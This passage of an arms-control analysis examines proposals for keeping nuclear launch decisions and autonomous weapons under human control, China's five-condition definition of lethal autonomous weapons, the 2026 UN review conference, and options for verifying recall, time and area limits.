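Here n is the number of invented threats a year, a is the chance that other systems fail to correct one, b is the chance that operators who check the original data miss the mistake, and c is the chance that leaders then order a launch. If n is 1, a is 1 in 1,000, and b and c are each 1 in 100, the risk is exactly one in 10 million. These figures are made up, but they show how much the risk depends on the people involved. If automation bias makes the operators accept half of the mistakes that reach them, b rises to 1 in 2 and the risk becomes one in 200,000, or 50 times the cap. c might also be higher if leaders have three minutes to decide.

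The cap has a clear advantage over the Lima sentence because it covers all the steps before a launch. It would also count China's move to launch on warning against China, since a false alarm could then lead to a launch. To stay under the cap, China would need a far better warning system, and it might have to require radar confirmation or go back to waiting for an attack to land before retaliating.

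The greatest weakness of the proposed cap is that nobody can measure a risk so small. The nine nuclear states have together operated nuclear weapons for about 500 years without an accidental launch. That record supports only the conclusion, with 95% confidence, that the annual risk for one state is below about 3 in 500, or 0.6%, which is 60,000 times the cap. Governments would have to use models to show that the risk is lower, and each would need to trust the others' models of systems it could not inspect. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method is weak on human and organizational failures. Political control affects exactly these failures, and the calculation would miss, for example, an officer who is afraid to report a fault.

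The approach could also permit what the Lima statement was meant to prevent, because a state might calculate that an automatic launch system carried less risk than tired officers. Saltini and Pan want the two governments to build on their existing promise, so the cap would have to supplement human control. They also acknowledge that governments may find they can't calculate the risk with any confidence, or that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little the promise of human control guarantees.

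### A treaty against automatic launch

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that several nuclear states agree to ban automated nuclear launch and each write the ban into its own law. Like the Lima statement, this would limit automated launch, but it would bind more governments and last longer than one leader's promise. They expect compliance to be extremely hard or perhaps impossible to verify. No government would hand over the source code of its launch system, because an enemy might find a weakness in it.

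Their own research suggests how such a treaty could still have some effect. A government that wants to frighten an enemy with an automatic system has to announce that it has one, and the announcement would be evidence of a violation. Other states could then impose sanctions, which Schwartz and Horowitz also recommend. A secret system meant only for retaliation, like the Soviet Union's Perimeter, would be much harder to detect, so the treaty would work best against automation used as a threat.

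Domestic law would reinforce the treaty more in some countries than in others. A US president would have to persuade Congress to repeal the domestic ban or risk a public fight over breaking it. Law is a weaker check in China and North Korea, where the leader controls the legislature. To join the treaty, North Korea would also have to change its law requiring automatic retaliation in some circumstances, and Russia would have to decide whether its Perimeter system counts as automated. Britain and France should find the treaty easy to accept because they have already promised human control.

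Schwartz and Horowitz also favour stronger second-strike forces. These could do more than the treaty for a state that fears a first strike, but building them may frighten its rival.

### Looking for terms Beijing could accept

Perry World House (2026), a University of Pennsylvania institute that Horowitz directs, has started a project to find measures that could win support in both Beijing and Washington. It considers agreements on AI in nuclear forces more promising than nuclear arms control or AI agreements in general. Governments have readily rejected letting an algorithm launch weapons by itself, and the institute wants to use their interest in this issue to address nuclear risks that the old treaties no longer limit.

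Perry World House also answers two common objections to agreements on AI. The first is that the technology changes too quickly, to which it replies that armed forces take years to absorb a new technology, so an agreement would not be out of date within months. The second is that private companies develop most of the technology. The institute sees this as an advantage, because commercial standards and testing methods are partly public and an agreement could refer to them without exposing secret programmes. For instance, two governments might promise to test warning software against the same published standard while keeping the results to themselves.

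Such a standard could limit AI's role in the identification and assessment steps, which the Lima statement does not cover. It might suit China better than inspections, since China could apply it without revealing how its command system works. But its value would depend on how closely it reflected the conditions of a real nuclear crisis, and there is almost no data on those.

| Proposal | Step it would limit | What outsiders could check | Who could accept it |
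|---|---|---|---|
| Sisson's rule on cyberattacks | Authorizing an attack on the other side's command system | Very little, because traces of an attack may not show who ordered it | The United States and China, if they trust each other not to cheat |
| Jiang's red line and definition | Authorize | Whether the governments publish the same definition | The United States and China, if the definition permits their current systems |
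| Jiang's hotline | None directly, but it could correct a mistaken assessment | Whether anyone answers | The United States more easily than China |
| Saltini and Pan's cap | Every step that adds to the risk of accidental launch | The method, but not the secret data | States that plan to wait for an attack to land more easily than those that launch on warning |
| Schwartz and Horowitz's treaty | Authorize | National laws and public threats | The United States, China, Britain and France; possibly Russia |
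| Shared testing standards, one option for Perry World House | Identify and assess | The standard, but not the results | Possibly China, since it need not open its command system |

### What inspectors could see

None of these proposals would let one government verify whether the other had delegated nuclear decisions to AI. Photographs can reveal a missile silo but not what software is running, and officers could replace the software an hour after an inspection. Even an honest demonstration would prove only that a human was in the loop that day.

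Physical arrangements are easier to check than software, and storing warheads apart from missiles rules out automatic launch in peacetime. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors visited missile bases and counted warheads on selected missiles. If China and the United States agreed to keep some of their warheads in storage, inspectors could use a similar method to check, without seeing any software.

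It would suit China's old posture much better than its new one, and would hardly suit the American posture at all. It could not cover submarines on patrol, and China has never allowed foreign inspectors to count its warheads. Unlike the promise Biden and Xi made in Lima, the limits that inspectors could verify most easily would require both governments to change their forces.

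## China's position in talks on autonomous weapons

China gave up little by promising in Lima to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, because Xi already keeps that decision for himself. A similar promise about conventional weapons would restrict China more, because in a war the PLA would want its drones to keep fighting after losing contact. It would also cover thousands of decisions that Xi does not make himself, so it would have to specify how much human control is enough, which the Lima statement did not do.

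Governments have discussed rules on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as lasers designed to blind people. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. China has said since 2016 that it could support binding rules, but under the definition it prefers, they would ban almost no autonomous weapons.

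### The five conditions of 2018

China first backed a binding protocol in *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review* (2016), which also urged governments to agree on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. China's next paper, in April 2018, supplied a definition but dropped its support for a protocol. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) quotes the five characteristics that the April paper gave for such a weapon.

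| Condition | Meaning | What falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Reconnaissance drones and jammers |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | A weapon whose operator can change the task along the way |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | A weapon with a working recall or shut-off |
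| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims whatever the conditions or targets | A weapon programmed to attack only radars |
| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and gains abilities beyond what people expected | A weapon whose software stays fixed after launch |

The lethality condition excludes very few weapons that matter, but the autonomy condition excludes many more because it requires that no person intervene during the "entire process" of a task. If choosing the search area counts as part of the task, a person has nearly always intervened.

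Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, finds the termination condition perplexing because no armed force seems to want a weapon it could never stop. That claim may be too strong, since forces already use missiles that nobody can recall after launch. It is also unclear whether the condition covers a drone that cannot receive its shut-off command because of jamming.

A weapon with an indiscriminate effect would already break the laws of war, so a new ban would add little. Armed forces have their own reasons to avoid a weapon that evolves by learning in battle, since the enemy could manipulate what it learns.

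The 2018 list left some doubt about whether a weapon had to meet every condition to be banned, but China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposes to prohibit weapons with "all of the five characteristics", which is the narrowest way to apply them. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and this rule bans one of them. A rule against lethal, autonomous weapons that met at least one of the other three conditions would ban seven. Real weapons are not spread evenly among these combinations, but the counts illustrate how much requiring all five narrows the ban. The 2022 paper also says the list is "not limited to" these five, and the ban would shrink further if any added characteristics also became requirements.

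Two days after the date on the 2018 paper, China's delegation said it wanted a protocol against fully autonomous lethal weapons after all, but one "limited to use only", which would still let countries develop, build and store them. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

### The test applied to a loitering munition

Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition to spend up to an hour searching a set area for air-defence radars. It carries an explosive warhead, selects a radar and dives onto it without human approval of the target. The crew can recall it while the radio link works, and its software does not change in flight.

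| Condition | Does the munition meet it? |
|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes |
| Autonomy | Probably not, because the crew sets the area and can intervene |
| Impossibility of termination | No, at least while the link works |
| Indiscriminate effect | No, because it looks only for radars |
| Evolution | No |

The munition meets only one of the conditions in China's proposed ban, so the ban would not cover it. It would be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's directive because it selects and engages targets without further intervention. It would probably also count as an "AI weapon" under the PLA's own dictionary. The 2011 edition, quoted by Kania, defines the term as a weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically.

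A much more dangerous version of the munition would also fall outside the ban, as long as its software did not learn. If the designers removed the recall command, cut the crew out of the task and let the munition attack anything that moved, it would meet the other four conditions. The laws of war already forbid the use of such a weapon.

### From restraint to "acceptable" weapons

China's December 2021 position paper covered military AI in general. Presenting it in Geneva, arms control ambassador Li Song said that countries, "especially great powers", should show restraint in developing AI weapons. According to the South China Morning Post, Li also opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority". The phrase seems aimed at the United States, and a country trying to catch up can easily accept such a limit. The Next Web stated the basic objection to the policy in the title of a 2021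 article, *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons*.

The 2022 paper was more specific, dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them "at any time". Each country would choose how to ensure this.

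Many weapons fit neither category. A missile that attacks only warships and does not learn, but that nobody can recall, is not unacceptable, because it meets only some of the five conditions. It is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. The same is true of the loitering munition once an enemy has jammed its link. The 2022 paper does not make clear whether China would allow only acceptable weapons or forbid only unacceptable ones. Allowing only acceptable weapons would be a severe limit, and it would rule out swarms that fight on after losing contact. Forbidding only unacceptable ones would rule out almost no weapons.

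In later statements, China kept the language of human control and postponed the treaty. In 2024 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that the relevant weapons "should remain under human control". In its *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), the ministry supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", once governments had agreed on a description of the weapons and the scope of the rules.

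In November 2025 the government published a white paper on arms control that discussed military AI in similarly general terms. In its *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the convention that month, China asked governments to balance "legitimate military security needs" against humanitarian concerns and did not mention a binding instrument.

### The military AI summits

China has become less supportive of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea started outside the UN. It supported a brief, non-binding call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. (It declined to endorse a separate American declaration that year.) It did not endorse the longer document from the Seoul summit in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present signed a declaration, but China did not.

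The United States also stayed out in 2026, though it had endorsed the Seoul document. China's absence is therefore weak evidence about centralized states in particular. China may also prefer UN talks, where it can help write the text and block what it dislikes.

### The 2026 review conference

In early September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), a machine-generated transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records general relief at the group's success. According to the UN transcript of the meeting's second day, these elements include a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life. Austria complained that a few delegations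 had forced deletions and "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

The agreed description partly met China's condition for treaty talks. Austria, New Zealand, Panama and Sri Lanka called for negotiations on binding rules at the meeting. China welcomed the report and favoured developing new rules, but asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate for the next stage. Its diplomats may have thought that the scope of the rules was still unsettled, or that conditions would not be mature while the United States and Russia were opposed.

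The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding. The conference's Swiss president called the outcome a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the result as watered down.

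Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states at the conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Worldwide, it counts 130 supporters and about a dozen opponents, including the United States, Israel and Russia, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026).

The press reports blame the United States and Russia, not China, for the outcome. That is weak evidence that China supports a treaty, because under a consensus rule a government that prefers delay does not have to object if others are certain to do so.

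| Country | Binding treaty | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, "when the conditions are mature" | Weapons should remain under it, by measures each state chooses |
| United States | Prefers voluntary norms | Requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its own policy |
| Russia | Sees no convincing case for new restrictions | Accepts it, but each state should decide its form |
| India | Considers a treaty premature | Calls human judgement and oversight essential |

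Countries' positions on a proposed autonomous weapons treaty do not follow their political systems. India and the United States are both democracies, but their positions are closer to Russia's than to Austria's or New Zealand's. In December 2023, India voted against the first UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, while China abstained. Whether a country has advanced weapons, or expects to need them against a strong rival, seems to predict opposition to a treaty better than how tightly its leaders control their officers.

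### Why China takes this position

One explanation is that central control makes it easy for China to accept a rule requiring human command. Kania wrote in 2018 that the PLA's command culture reflects reluctance to give much autonomy to people, "let alone machines". A party that fears independent officers gives up little by promising that people will control weapons, particularly if supervision from headquarters counts as control.

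This explains the language about human control but not the five conditions. A leadership mainly worried about losing control would want to ban every lethal weapon that nobody could stop, including accurate ones that do not learn, but China's definition would allow most of these weapons.

Competition with the United States explains China's definition of autonomous weapons better. China is buying autonomous systems, expects to face American forces that have them too, and does not want to give up weapons that its rival keeps. A narrow ban and an indefinite delay would both preserve its options. The timing loosely fits this explanation, since China dropped its written support for a protocol in 2018, less than a year after a national plan called for AI in military command and equipment.

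China may also hope that an ambiguous position will put pressure on its rivals. Kania suggests that supporting a ban could embarrass the United States and other democracies, whose publics care more about the issue, while the details of China's position leave the PLA unrestricted. Kania links this to the PLA's idea of "legal warfare", using law to restrict and discredit an opponent. But in September 2026 China passed up the chance to demand a treaty that the United States and Russia would probably have blocked and been blamed for blocking, which suggests that embarrassing Washington was not its main aim.

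| Evidence to look for | If control matters most | If competition matters most | If pressure on rivals matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's response to a ban on all lethal weapons that nobody can stop | Accepts it | Accepts it only if its rivals do | Praises it but resists details that bind the PLA |
| What PLA drones do after losing contact | Return or shut down | Continue if that gives an advantage | Continue, whatever diplomats have said |
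| China's response if the United States accepts binding limits | Little change | Becomes more willing | Finds new objections |

The second row would be the most revealing but is the hardest to observe. Published PLA rules would help, but in 2020 Kania knew of no Chinese equivalent to the Pentagon's directive. China may also have no single motive. Kania points out that its diplomats and armed forces may not share a view, so the 2018 paper could be a compromise between people who wanted a ban and people who wanted the weapons.

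Current evidence suggests that China refuses to give up some capabilities mainly because it is competing with other powers, and that central control makes certain other promises easy for it to make. If so, China might accept a real limit on autonomous weapons, but only if it also binds the United States.

### Recall, time and area

China's phrase "suspended at any time" is a promising starting point for negotiators, who could ask how it applies when a weapon loses radio contact. A strict rule would require the weapon to return, land or disable itself. The military objection is that an enemy could then defeat a whole swarm with a jammer. An enemy who learned to imitate the shut-off command could do the same.

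Limits on time and area avoid much of this problem, because a timer inside the weapon works without a radio. The Red Cross has recommended such limits since 2021. A munition that flies at 180 km an hour can get 180 km from its launcher in an hour, which puts about 102,000 square km within reach. A ten-minute limit reduces the distance to 30 km and cuts the area by a factor of 36, to about 2,800 square km.

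A short time limit on autonomous operation would hamper China in a war over Taiwan, because the strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest and the flight across could use up much of the limit. Negotiators could exclude that flight by counting time only from when the weapon begins searching for targets. Limits on time and area might suit a centralized state better than requiring local officers to supervise the weapons, because headquarters could set both limits before launch and nobody at the front could extend them.

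Another possible limit concerns targets. In its 2022 paper, China asked the experts to distinguish weapons that attack equipment from weapons that attack people. It did not propose banning the second kind, but the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has called for a ban. Both China and the United States could give up autonomous weapons that attack individual soldiers and still keep those that attack ships, radars and missiles. The boundary would be hard to draw because an attack on a ship can also kill its crew.

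The military hotline that Jiang proposed for AI incidents would also be useful here. If a Chinese drone stopped responding near an American destroyer, a duty officer could use the hotline to report the drone's position, what it had been told to look for and when its fuel would run out. This could be one of the messages that China's leaders approve in advance. The two defence ministries already have a 2014 memorandum on safe behaviour between ships and aircraft, and could add rules for uncrewed ones.

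Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, reports that the head of the UN's disarmament research institute has called for pragmatic talks of this sort. China, in its 2022 paper, supports exchanges through case studies and "scenario workshops". Officers from both countries could consider the same case, such as a jammed munition 20 km from a warship, and say whether they consider the weapon acceptable. That would expose disagreements about human control without revealing any software.

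### Checking software

As with India's Harops, it is hard to tell how autonomous a weapon is by looking at it. A senior Chinese missile designer quoted by Kania expected future cruise missiles to let commanders control them in flight, give them new tasks or simply "fire and forget". The same missile could comply with a rule on human control in one mode and break it in another, with no visible change.

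Governments could test behaviour instead. Observers might watch a crew launch a munition and cut its link, then see whether it turns back. If it did so in all 30 of 30 trials, they could be 95% confident that this version of the software fails less than about 10% of the time. Showing a failure rate below 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 trials without a failure. As with nuclear command systems, though, the owner could change the software afterwards, and would be most tempted to do so in a war.

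Each weapon could keep a log for use after an incident, recording its instructions, any loss of contact and its choice of target. Its owner could regularly send the other side a digital fingerprint of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the weapon later hit the wrong ship, the owner could release the log, and the other side could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had edited it since the owner sent the code. But the log could have been false from the start, and an owner with something to hide could refuse to release it.

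Inspectors could check a limit on a weapon's endurance more easily than a limit on its autonomy, because the size of its battery or fuel tank restricts how long it can search, whatever its software permits. But an endurance limit would prohibit a long-range drone even if a person controlled every shot, and would allow a short-range drone that chose its own targets.

Outsiders can also learn about China's autonomous weapons from its exports, because buyers find out what the weapons can do. In November 2019 the American defence secretary, Mark Esper, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones to the Middle East "advertised as capable of full autonomy". A month earlier, China's delegation at the UN had called for a binding instrument to prevent "automated killing by machines". An agreement to export only weapons with a working shut-off and a fixed time limit would not restrict the PLA's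 own arsenal, so it would be easier for Beijing to accept. Customers, and anyone who recovered the weapons from a battlefield, could provide evidence of whether China complied.
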